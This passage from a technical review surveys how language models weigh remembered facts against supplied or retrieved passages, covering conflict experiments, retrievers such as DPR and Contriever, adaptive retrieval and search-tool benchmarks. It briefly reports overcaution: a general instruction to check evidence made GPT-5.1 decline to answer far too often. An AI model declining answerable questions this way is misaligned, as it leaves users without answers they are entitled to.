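susceptibility of the question = (0.45 + 3 × 0.07) / 4                   ≈ 0.17
```

If the model knew less about Slovenia, the same sentence might raise the probability of "Oz" to 90%. The sentence's persuasion score would then be about 0.79 and the question's susceptibility about 0.29.

Du and colleagues calculated the scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, 50 invented by GPT-4, and 600 short contexts. In Pythia-6.9b, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and 61 with yes-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed none. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when an entity and its answer had often appeared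 close together in Pythia's training text, but the correlation was modest (−0.23). Scores for rare pairs ranged from low to high, while very common pairs seldom had high scores.

In every model, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than those that did not for at least 95% of the open questions. Starting a claim with "Definitely" made it more persuasive for most yes-no questions but for few open ones. Wording an update to sound certain is therefore unlikely to help much with open questions, at least with these models.

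A context that makes a model surer of its remembered answer can get as high a persuasion score as one that changes the answer. Du and colleagues checked how closely the score tracked actual changes of answer in Pythia-6.9b. Contexts that led the model to give the context's answer scored significantly higher than the rest for 59% of open questions and only 34% of yes-no questions. The score was also calculated from next-token probabilities alone, so it can't distinguish between answers that start with the same token. The update rate is still a more direct measure of whether an update works, but the scores are more useful for finding out which facts a model will give up easily and which kinds of text affect it.

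### Why larger models sometimes update less and sometimes more

Larger models were harder to update in Longpre's experiments with T5 readers, but easier in Si and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3. The T5 result is what one might expect, since larger models remember more. The T5 readers' memorisation ratio on training questions rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. For GPT-3, the ratio was 26.9% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 11.0% in the 175-billion-parameter model.

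The 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* mostly follow Longpre's pattern. Across all six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it kept the remembered answer was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model kept it more often. This is partly because small models had never stored many of the facts. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors, whom the smaller models could not name at all, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models knew.

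The trend also differed between model families. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it was strong in the Qwen3 base models (0.85) and weak in GPT-2 (0.20). In Pythia, it reversed for company headquarters, with larger models keeping the remembered answer less often.

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason, could matter more than model size. It lowered the share of remembered answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. On questions about book authors, the share fell by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rose by 62 in the Ministral-3 model of the same size. In these tests, every model completed plain text, and only the first ten tokens of its reply counted. Post-trained models normally receive prompts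 in a chat format, and the reasoning versions had no room to reason, so the figures may not describe ordinary use. The wording of the question could also matter more than model size.

The opposite results for T5 and GPT-3 most likely come from what each model had learned to do with a passage. Longpre and colleagues trained their readers on retrieved passages that often lacked the answer. When the answer was missing, a reader could reduce its training errors only by memorising it, and a larger reader can memorise more answers. In support of this, the memorisation ratio rose when they trained readers on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often. The ratio fell when they trained readers on passages that always contained the answer. It also fell when they added word-swapped passages to the training data without changing the reader's size.

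In Si's size comparison, every demonstration paired an edited passage with a matching answer, which showed the model that it should answer from the passage rather than from memory. Larger models are generally better at learning a task from examples. The smaller GPT-3 model also gave more answers that matched neither the passage nor its remembered answer, which suggests that it often failed to do the reading task.

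With ordinary demonstrations, Si's default model had a ratio of about 70%, so a large GPT-3 model could also keep most of its remembered answers. Si and colleagues did not report results for the two smaller models with those demonstrations. If the explanation is right, the order of the two would probably reverse, with the 175-billion-parameter model keeping more of its remembered answers.

Xie's results show a similar dependence on the prompt. With word-swapped passages, Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept their remembered answers more often than the 7-billion-parameter models of the same families. With two fluent passages supporting the new answer, the gap on PopQA almost vanished, with memorisation ratios of 2.6% for the small Llama2 model and 3.0% for the large one, and 1.7% and 4.6% for the two Vicuna models. A larger model remembers more and also follows the prompt better. Larger models therefore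 seem more likely to keep their remembered answers when the evidence or the task is unclear, but size makes much less difference when both are clear.

### When the model has already given its answer

In most conflict tests, the model sees the passage before it has said anything about the question. In a conversation, a user may instead ask first and supply the update after a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata argues that studies of knowledge conflicts seem to disagree partly because they mix such situations, and divides them into three regimes:

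| Regime | What the prompt contains | What should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source updating | A passage and a question | The quality of the passage |
| Competitive integration | A passage and the model's own answer | How well the model knows the fact |
| Task-appropriate selection | An instruction on which source to use | The instruction |

The experiments did not vary passage quality, so the entry for single-source updating is based on the difference between Longpre's and Xie's results. A test of prior answers supports the middle row, and the strong effect of instructions supports the last row.

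That test used 450 PopQA questions in three equal groups, from subjects with 27 Wikipedia page views a month to subjects with almost half a million. Each model first answered every question without evidence. One version of the conflict prompt reported this answer in a sentence ("You said ...") before giving the false claim and repeating the question. Another rebuilt the conversation, with the original question, the model's answer as its own earlier reply, and then a new message from the user. The message began "New source disagrees." and continued with the same claim and question. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim:

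| Model | Claim alone | Earlier answer reported | Earlier answer in conversation | In conversation, obscure subjects | In conversation, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
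| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Telling GPT-5.5 what it had answered earlier made almost no difference, but putting that answer in the conversation lowered the rate at which it followed the passage by 14 points. Nearly all of the fall was on subjects of medium or high popularity. The paper's results give 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for obscure facts, though its discussion gives that figure for well-known ones. DeepSeek's fall looks the largest, but about a quarter of its replies in the conversation matched neither the passage nor its remembered answer, so not all of the fall was a return to memory.

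The conversation's prompt was also the only one that contained the words "New source disagrees", which signal a conflict and may lead the model to choose between the sources. Measuring the effect of the earlier answer alone would require a prompt with the same words but no earlier answer.

Resisting the claim was not always a fault, since all the claims were meant to be false. When the prompt reported Llama 4 Maverick's earlier answer, the model followed the claim on 83.0% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly. The other models showed no significant difference. It is still safest for a user with a verified update to give it together with the question, or to start a new conversation if the model has already answered.

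### Reasoning that has gone out of date

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, can contain a conclusion that newer evidence contradicts, for example when a program searches again after the model has finished reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested whether the model then follows the new evidence or the old trace.

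They used questions from HotpotQA and from MuSiQue, another set of questions that take several steps. For each question, they kept the original evidence and made an edited version with a different answer, using Longpre's kind of word swap. A second model had to find the intended answer in each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. The model under test then wrote one trace from the original evidence and another from the edited evidence. Li and colleagues kept the pairs in which each trace stated the answer that its own evidence supported, and crossed the two traces with the two versions:

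| Evidence when answering | Trace written from original evidence | Trace written from edited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both support the original answer | Conflict |
| Edited | Conflict | Both support the edited answer |

The conflict cells show which source the model follows, and the other two show how well it answers when the sources agree. Each version of the evidence is paired with each trace, so the results do not depend only on cases where the model's memory favours one side.

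The model answered in one of two ways. In continuation, the prompt contained the new evidence followed by the old trace, placed where the model's own thinking normally goes, and the model went straight on to the answer. In a separate call, a new request asked for a short answer, with the trace as ordinary text from the user and the evidence after it. The model did no further reasoning in either case. It followed the current evidence in these shares of the conflicts:

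| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The model still used the trace in the separate call. On HotpotQA, when the trace and evidence agreed, gpt-oss-20b answered about 96% of the questions correctly with or without the separate call, and removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both cases. A test that only deletes the trace would therefore not have shown the difference between the two setups.

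Memory also had some influence. When gpt-oss-20b continued from a HotpotQA trace with the true answer, it followed the edited evidence 16.3% of the time. When the trace had the false answer and the evidence was true, memory could have supported the evidence, and the model followed the evidence 31.7% of the time. It still repeated the trace's false conclusion 61.7% of the time.

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, the order of the texts explained most of the gap between the two methods. Putting the evidence before the trace in the separate call lowered Gemma's rate on HotpotQA from 74.2% to 37.8% and Qwen's from 60.1% to 28.8%. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20b's rate by only 7.2 points, so for that model the position of the trace in the thinking section, or the accompanying instruction, must matter more. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning didn't make any of the three rely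 on it more. Similarly, a sentence reporting GPT-5.5's earlier answer didn't affect its response.

Asking the model to check its trace didn't help either. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to compare the trace with the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed, but it still had to answer immediately after the trace. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of the HotpotQA conflicts, slightly less than without the instruction. When they had it reason again over the new evidence, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be outdated, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of them. This took about twice as many tokens as continuation, counting those in the old trace.

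A program that searches again should have the model reason afresh over the new results rather than append them to finished reasoning. If that takes too much compute, the program should send a separate request with the new evidence last. The separate request works less well when the results include irrelevant passages. When Li and colleagues added the datasets' distracting passages, gpt-oss-20b's rate on MuSiQue fell from 62.1% to 41.3%, and it followed the old reasoning more often than the evidence.

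Good evidence helps more when the model has it before it starts reasoning. Given both relevant and distracting passages, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the ordinary MuSiQue questions correctly. Removing the distracting passages after it had written its reasoning trace raised this to 39.5%, and removing them beforehand raised it to 47.0%.

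## Retrieving evidence and adding it to the prompt

In the conflict tests, researchers supplied the passage and the model only had to use it. A user with a new question must first find a passage, often among millions. Retrieval improves an answer only if it finds a passage with the right answer and the model gives that answer.

### From a collection to a prompt

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, described a retriever known as DPR. The retrieval part of the GPT-3 experiments follows much the same steps:

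1. Split the collection into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each block.
2. Turn every passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, with a neural network called an encoder. A good encoder gives similar vectors to texts about the same thing, even if they share few words.
3. When a question arrives, turn it into a vector of the same length.
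4. Score each passage by the dot product of its vector with the question's: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. Rank the passages by score and keep the best few.
5. Put these passages in the prompt before the question.

The title helps because a block from the middle of a biography may never name its subject. Fixed-length blocks worked better than natural paragraphs in early trials, and overlapping the blocks did not help.

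A network that reads the question and a passage together can judge the match better than a dot product, but it would have to process all 21 million passages again for every question. With separate vectors, the passages are encoded and indexed only once. Encoding them took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the search index took another 8.5 hours. The system then handled 995 questions per second.

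The collection has a cutoff date, just as a model does. Karpukhin and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, and several later studies used the same copy to keep their results comparable. A passage from that copy can correct an answer that a model misremembers, but it can't include anything that happened in 2019 or later. The passage may also be more outdated than what a newer model remembers. A system meant to update answers therefore needs a collection that someone keeps current.

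### Matching words and matching meanings

The usual retriever before DPR was BM25, which needs no training. It scores a passage by the words the passage shares with the question, giving more points for rare words and adjusting for repetition and passage length. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate its weakness with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage saying that Sala Baker played "the villain Sauron". BM25 gives the passage no points for "villain" because the word isn't in the question, but an encoder can learn that it means much the same as "bad guy".

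DPR's encoders learn this from questions paired with passages that answer them. Training raises the score of the right passage and lowers the scores of wrong ones. Most of the wrong passages are the right passages for other questions in the same batch. Karpukhin and colleagues also added harder wrong passages, which BM25 ranks highly but which lack the answer. With batches of 32 questions, adding one such passage per question raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 52.1% to 65.0%.

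About 1,000 labelled pairs were enough for DPR to beat BM25 on Natural Questions. On SQuAD, BM25 found an answer in the top 20 passages for 68.8% of questions, compared with 63.2% for DPR. SQuAD's questions share many words with the passages their writers were reading. Adding the BM25 and DPR scores together raised the SQuAD result to 71.5%, but did slightly worse than DPR alone on Natural Questions.

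### How Contriever learns without questions

Few organisations have thousands of labelled questions about their own documents. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) introduced Contriever, a retriever that learns from plain text instead. It treats two random extracts from the same document as a question and its matching passage, and extracts from other documents as wrong passages. Half of its training text came from Wikipedia and half from web pages.

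For one extract q, its partner k₊ and K extracts from other documents, the contrastive loss is:

```
score(q, k) = f(q) · f(k)

loss = − ln [ exp(score(q, k₊)/τ)
              / ( exp(score(q, k₊)/τ) + sum over i=1..K of exp(score(q, kᵢ)/τ) ) ]
```

Here f is the encoder. Contriever uses the same encoder for questions and passages, while DPR trains a separate one for each. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. The paper's formula omits the logarithm in the standard form of this loss. DPR's loss is the same with τ set to 1, so the methods differ mainly in where the matching pairs come from.

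Suppose τ is 1, the partner scores 2, and two extracts from other documents score 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the partner's score to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

The encoder learns more from the comparison when there are many wrong extracts. Contriever keeps the vectors from earlier batches in a queue and reuses them, which takes less compute than encoding thousands of new extracts each time. But the encoder changes during training, so old vectors would soon stop being comparable with new ones. A second copy of the encoder therefore produces the vectors for the queue, and its weights slowly follow those of the main encoder. Izacard and colleagues tried queues of 2,048 to 131,072 vectors and found that longer ones gave better retrieval on average.

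The two extracts may overlap, which teaches the encoder to treat shared words as a sign of relevance, much as BM25 does. They may also have little to do with each other, since a long article covers many subjects. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used the partly trained encoder to estimate how relevant the two extracts were to each other and gave irrelevant pairs less weight. This improved on Contriever's results.

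Retrieval recall, the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contains the correct answer, shows what the labelled pairs are worth. Izacard and colleagues report these figures:

| Retriever | Needs labelled pairs | Natural Questions, top 20 | Natural Questions, top 100 | TriviaQA, top 20 | TriviaQA, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 62.9% | 78.3% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
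| Contriever | No | 67.8% | 82.1% | 74.2% | 83.2% |
| DPR | Yes | 78.4% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Contriever roughly matches BM25, and DPR's advantage is largest when the prompt has room for only a few passages.

A trained retriever can go out of date too. On searches about COVID-19, Contriever did worse than BM25. Izacard and colleagues link this to Contriever's training text, which all predates the pandemic. BM25 matches words directly, so it can find a new name as soon as it appears. For a store of recent updates, a word-matching search is therefore worth running alongside a trained retriever.

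### GPT-3 with retrieved passages

Si and colleagues used Contriever to find Wikipedia passages for GPT-3. They put the top five or ten before the test question and left the 16 demonstrations as plain questions and answers, because the prompt had limited room. A shortened version, with an invented question, would look like this:

```
Question: What is the chemical symbol for gold?
Answer: Au

Question: Which ocean lies to the west of Portugal?
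Answer: the Atlantic

[passage 1]
[passage 2]
...
[passage 10]
Question: Who designed the Sydney Opera House?
Answer:
```

The closed-book test used the same demonstrations, so only the passages differed. The figures below are exact match, with retrieval recall in brackets:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, closed-book | 40.6 | 73.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-3, five passages | 43.3 (61.8%) | 75.6 (69.6%) | 31.7 (48.8%) |
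| GPT-3, ten passages | 44.2 (70.5%) | 76.0 (75.1%) | 34.0 (57.7%) |
| DPR-BERT | 41.5 | 56.8 | 24.1 |
| Atlas, 11 billion parameters | 42.4 | 74.5 | – |

Adding ten passages to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 3.6 points on Natural Questions, 2.4 on TriviaQA and 13.8 on SQuAD. Si and colleagues suggest that the gain was largest on SQuAD because its answers are taken word for word from Wikipedia. GPT-3 also had the most room to improve on SQuAD, since it had answered only a fifth of the questions from memory. Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without a passage.

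DPR-BERT and Atlas were both trained for the task. DPR-BERT combines DPR with a reader that picks out a span of words from the retrieved passages, and both parts were trained on thousands of questions. Atlas is a language model that works with a retriever, and the version scored here was trained on only 64 examples. GPT-3 with ten passages beat both on every dataset with a score to compare.

Retrieval explains only part of this. Without any passages, GPT-3 was already 16.8 points ahead of DPR-BERT on TriviaQA and less than a point behind Atlas. On SQuAD, the comparison uses a weak version of DPR-BERT. Its score of 24.1 matches what Karpukhin and colleagues report for a retriever trained on four other datasets. They scored 29.8 with DPR trained on SQuAD itself and 38.1 with BM25 instead, four points above GPT-3 with ten passages.

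The recall figures in Si and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment are also surprisingly high. Izacard and colleagues report that Contriever finds an answer in the top five passages for 47.8% of Natural Questions and 59.4% of TriviaQA, compared with 61.8% and 69.6% in the GPT-3 experiment. Si and colleagues' recall with ten passages is even higher than Izacard and colleagues' with 20. Si and colleagues describe their retriever as unsupervised, but Contriever also has a version trained further on labelled search queries. Using that version would explain the higher recall, as might using a different copy of Wikipedia. The explanation doesn't change the exact match scores, but it affects whether someone repeating the experiment with the unsupervised version should expect the same recall.

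### Why 70.5% recall gave 44.2% exact match

The passages in the prompt contained the answer to 70.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, but GPT-3 scored 44.2%. So for at least 26% of the questions, the answer was in the prompt but GPT-3's reply didn't match it.

The gain over memory was even smaller than this suggests. Some of the retrieved answers were ones that GPT-3 already knew, but many can't have been:

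```
wrong without passages                 100 − 40.6 = 59.4%
answer in the ten passages                          70.5%
smallest possible overlap       59.4 + 70.5 − 100 = 29.9%
```

For at least 29.9% of the questions, therefore, GPT-3 had missed the answer and retrieval had found it. The score rose by 3.6 points. On SQuAD, the same calculation gives at least 37.5%, and the score rose by 13.8 points. These are net gains, so GPT-3 may have corrected more answers than they show and got others wrong that it had right before.

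One reason is that recall only measures whether the answer's words appear in the passages. If the question is who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, a passage about Josh Shapiro's schooldays counts as a success because it contains his name. Such accidental matches become more common with more passages. This may be why, on Natural Questions, going from five to ten passages raised recall by 8.7 points but exact match by only 0.9.

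Exact match also rejects some correct answers, and a model can pick the wrong name from ten passages full of names. Trained readers have these problems too, so much of the gap between recall and accuracy is evidently not specific to prompting. DPR-BERT scored 41.5 on Natural Questions with 50 passages per question, although DPR finds an answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of the questions. DPR-BERT therefore answered correctly for at most 53% of the questions whose passages contained an answer. The corresponding limit for GPT-3 is 63%, but GPT-3 could also answer some questions from memory when retrieval failed.

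The 16 demonstrations may have widened the gap. They were plain question-answer pairs without passages, while the test question came with ten passages, so GPT-3 could have learned from them to answer from memory. In the conflict test, GPT-3 kept its remembered answer most often when the demonstrations had this format. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The effect may also have been smaller here than in the conflict test. That test included only questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly from memory, but retrieval can only fix questions it got wrong, and those wrong answers may often be guesses that evidence easily changes. Demonstrations with true passages might not have helped on Natural Questions either, since in the conflict test they made a clear difference only on SQuAD.

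A direct test would be to give each demonstration one passage and change nothing else. At 100 words per passage, this would add 1,600 words to the prompt. Giving every demonstration ten passages, to match the test question exactly, would add 16,000.

### When memory is better than retrieval

Retrieval can also make answers worse. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA and used it to compare answers with and without retrieval. They gave text-davinci-003 no demonstrations and, when using retrieval, only the top passage. They counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Adding the passage retrieved by Contriever changed 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

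They also report how often the passage contained the answer in each group. From these figures, one can work out approximately how the passage affected accuracy when it contained the answer and when it did not:

| Passage contains the answer | Share of questions | Correct without the passage | Correct with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| No | 58% | 22% | 10% |

When the passage contained the answer, the model answered correctly 84% of the time, well above the 63% limit for Si's experiment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because PopQA's questions are simpler and its scoring is more lenient. But the model may also have done better because it had only one passage to read and no demonstrations that could lead it to answer from memory. When the passage lacked the answer, the model got about half of the questions wrong that it would have answered correctly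 without the passage.

Mallen and colleagues therefore had the model skip retrieval when it probably knew the answer. Their method, Adaptive Retrieval, looks up how many views the Wikipedia page of the question's subject gets. If the number is below a threshold, the method retrieves a passage. Otherwise, the model answers from memory. They used questions with known answers to set a separate threshold for each kind of question, such as who directed a film or where someone was born.

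The best version of Adaptive Retrieval scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with GenRead, a method in which the model writes a background passage from memory. Adaptive Retrieval also halved the cost of using GPT-3, since prompts without passages are shorter. With BM25 as the retriever, it retrieved passages for only 40% of the questions given to text-davinci-003. For models with a few billion parameters, it retrieved them almost every time, because there were few subjects on which the models' memory was more reliable than the retrieved passages.

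Contriever did better than BM25 on PopQA overall, but BM25 did better on questions about the most obscure subjects. For those questions, an exact match on a rare name is a strong clue.

Popularity is a poor guide to when retrieval is needed for facts that change. The governor of a large state has a popular Wikipedia page, so a popularity rule would tend to skip retrieval for a question about who holds the office, even though the answer can change at the next election. The rule suits fixed facts, such as a birthplace or a film's director, which make up much of PopQA.

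A program can also use the model's own confidence to decide when to retrieve, which doesn't require knowing the subject's page views. In closed-book tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 was right on 88.5% of the half of TriviaQA questions where it gave its answer the highest probability. A passage would have few errors to correct on such questions and could mislead the model. However, Elbadry and colleagues found that models are about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones. A program should therefore retrieve whenever the answer could have changed, and use confidence or popularity only for other questions.

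Newer models still need retrieval for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested them on open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, it rose by 0.13 percentage points per month of release date, which is not distinguishable from zero. If knowledge had become as compressible as reasoning skill, the increase would have been about 1.3 points per month. A small model from 2026 may reason far better than one of the same size from 2023, but it is no better at remembering rare facts.

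### How many passages, and in what order

More passages make it more likely that one contains the answer, but each additional one helps less. Going from five to ten passages raised GPT-3's score by 0.9 points on Natural Questions, 0.4 on TriviaQA and 2.3 on SQuAD. For DPR-BERT, Karpukhin and colleagues found 50 passages best on Natural Questions, but ten scored only 0.7 points lower. Ten is therefore a reasonable starting number for short factual questions, and a set of test questions can show whether more passages help enough to justify a longer prompt.

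Ranking a long list of candidates again makes better use of it. A fast retriever picks perhaps 100 passages, and a slower model, called a cross-encoder, reads each one together with the question and scores the match. Izacard and colleagues tested this on BEIR, a collection of search tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. A cross-encoder raised the average quality of Contriever's top ten results from 46.6 to 50.2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. The prompt can then include fewer passages and still keep those most likely to help.

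The order of passages makes no difference to DPR-BERT, which scores each passage separately and takes its answer from the highest-scoring one. GPT-3 and its successors read all the passages as one text, so the order could matter. Si and colleagues did not report comparing different passage orders, but they found that GPT-3 was sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. In a test of gender stereotypes, the gap between its accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype and its accuracy on sentences that contradict one was 8.1 points when the 16 demonstrations were in random order, and 21.0 points when all those that contradicted stereotypes came last.

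More direct evidence comes from the experiments with outdated reasoning traces, where two of three models followed the evidence much more often when it came after the trace. Neither result shows which order is best for ten passages. A simple test is to give the model the same passages in several random orders. If the answer changes, the order is influencing it. In that case, putting the strongest passage last, next to the question, is worth trying first, and a shorter list with fewer competing answers is probably safer.

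### Whether the passages are sufficient

Researchers can calculate recall because they have the correct answers, but a user must judge from the passages alone whether they support an answer. A passage can contain the words of the answer without supporting it. For example, one question in FACTS, a set of benchmarks from Google, asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave orphan drug status to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. The answer is October. Many passages contain the word "October", but the user needs one that links the ID to a drug and another that gives the date for that drug.

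DPR-BERT always takes the highest-scoring span of words from the highest-scoring passage, so it gives an answer even when its passages are insufficient. A language model can decline to answer, but a general instruction to check the evidence first can make it decline far too often, as happened with GPT-5.1 in Lai and Huang's tests.

A narrower check may avoid this. The program can ask the model to copy out the sentences that answer the question, then use string matching to verify that they appear in the passages. If the question takes several steps, the model should give a sentence for each. If the question is about the present, at least one sentence should include a date. When a sentence is missing, the program can search for that information next, which is more useful than a yes-or-no judgement about the whole set of passages. Passages that are false or contradict each other can pass this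 check and need separate treatment.

### Models that run their own searches

In the systems described so far, a program searches once, using the user's question, before the model writes anything. Many current models decide for themselves when to search, what to search for and whether the results are sufficient. The model writes a query, a program sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then either searches again or answers. For the DrugBank question, it could look up the ID first and then use the drug's name in its next query.

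Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models both closed-book and with search. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions whose answers are in Wikipedia but which five open models all got wrong. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps, and every model uses the same search engine. A judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as in SimpleQA, an earlier set of short factual questions from OpenAI. The table shows seven of the models. The last column is the share of questions left after subtracting the correct answers and the abstentions:

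| Model | Closed-book, correct | With search, correct | With search, abstained | With search, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
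| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The first two columns cover different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain from search. Cheng and colleagues compare scores on the same questions only in passing. On an early version of one group of two-step questions, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

The table does show that how well a model answers from memory is largely separate from how well it searches. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of the 15 models closed-book and thirteenth with search, while GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth closed-book and seventh with search. The selection of search questions may have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage, because the researchers dropped every question that its smaller relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer without searching. GPT-5 mini's closed-book score was low partly because it declined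 to answer 67.6% of the closed-book questions.

Models also differ in how well they judge whether their search results are sufficient. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini answered similar shares of the search questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 gave more than three times as many wrong answers because it rarely abstained. Searching more often didn't necessarily help. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score and averaged 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 averaged 4.5.

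The top scores rose a little in the following months. Mikhail Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro led both lists, scoring 78.9% closed-book and 85.6% with search.

Questions with one short answer are an easy case. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 220 investment research tasks, such as summarising what four power companies had said about growing demand over the past year. Financial experts divided a good answer to each task into points, about 52 on average, and a model's score is the average share of these points that its answers cover. The researchers work for Samaya AI, whose own system came first with 56.0%.

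Three models did the tasks twice, once with only their built-in web search and once with a fuller set of tools, including a database of US company filings, a page reader and a calculator. GPT-5.5's score rose from 20.7% to 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 33.0% to 45.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at about 30%. For two of the models, better access to sources improved the score more than most switches to a different model would have. With the fuller tools, the other models tested scored between 40.5% and 49.2%.

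Some models used the page reader without searching first. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each page a model tried to open was on a website from its earlier search results. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of attempts were for pages on other websites, such as the US financial regulator's. The share was about half as large for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and below 5% for every other model. Gemini 3.6 Flash never did this in 1,093 attempts.

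These addresses came from the model's memory, and they failed significantly more often than addresses from search results. Some pages did not exist, and others blocked automated readers. Each failure used up tokens and left an error message in the prompt. Like any other remembered answer, a remembered address may be wrong or may have become outdated since the model was trained. The count misses cases where a model found a website through search and then made up the address of a page on it.

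Despite this habit, Claude Fable 5 got the highest score of the nine models with the fuller tools, 49.2%. It averaged 16.6 tool calls per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 46.3 and scored 46.8%. Going straight to a well-known source can save a search when the address works. A program could allow this but require a search after the first failed address, so that the model doesn't keep guessing.

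## Handling evidence that is irrelevant, false or contradictory

A model that readily accepts corrections will also accept errors. Conflict tests use false passages as stand-ins for true updates, so a model that does well on them will answer that America fought Taiwan in the First World War if a passage supports that answer. A model often can't tell from the text alone whether a passage is a researcher's edit, a news report, an honest mistake or an attempt to deceive. Retrieval can also return passages that don't answer the question or that give conflicting answers.

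### When to follow the passage and when to weigh it

The simplest policy is to answer from the passage every time. It suits questions about a particular document, such as the notice period in a contract, and updates the user has already checked. Memory adds little in either case. The contract is probably not in the model's training text, and a model's confidence is a poor reason to reject an update, because models are about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones. Errors are also easier to repair, because a wrong answer can be traced to a document and corrected there. But the policy depends on reliable passages, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prompting methods assume them.

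That assumption often fails for open web search. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites the Google search summaries that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, presumably because the search returned mistaken or satirical pages. The alternative is to have the model compare each passage with what it remembers and reject those that seem wrong.

Which policy gives more right answers depends on how reliable the passages and the model's memory are. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with a correct passage. Suppose that a share p of the passages is correct, and that the model follows every passage and is therefore always wrong when the passage is:

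```
accuracy when following every passage = p × 94.1%
accuracy from memory alone            = 46.7%
break-even value of p                 = 46.7 / 94.1 ≈ 50%
```

On these questions, following every passage would beat ignoring them all even if nearly half of the passages were false. By the same calculation, the two approaches would break even when only 9% of passages were true for news from March 2024, which GPT-4o could seldom answer from memory, but 67% for drug doses and 68% for Olympic records. Following passages therefore makes the most sense for recent events and for collections that someone checks, while weighing them makes the most sense when the passages come from unvetted sources and concern settled facts that the model knows well.

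### Passages that do not contain the answer

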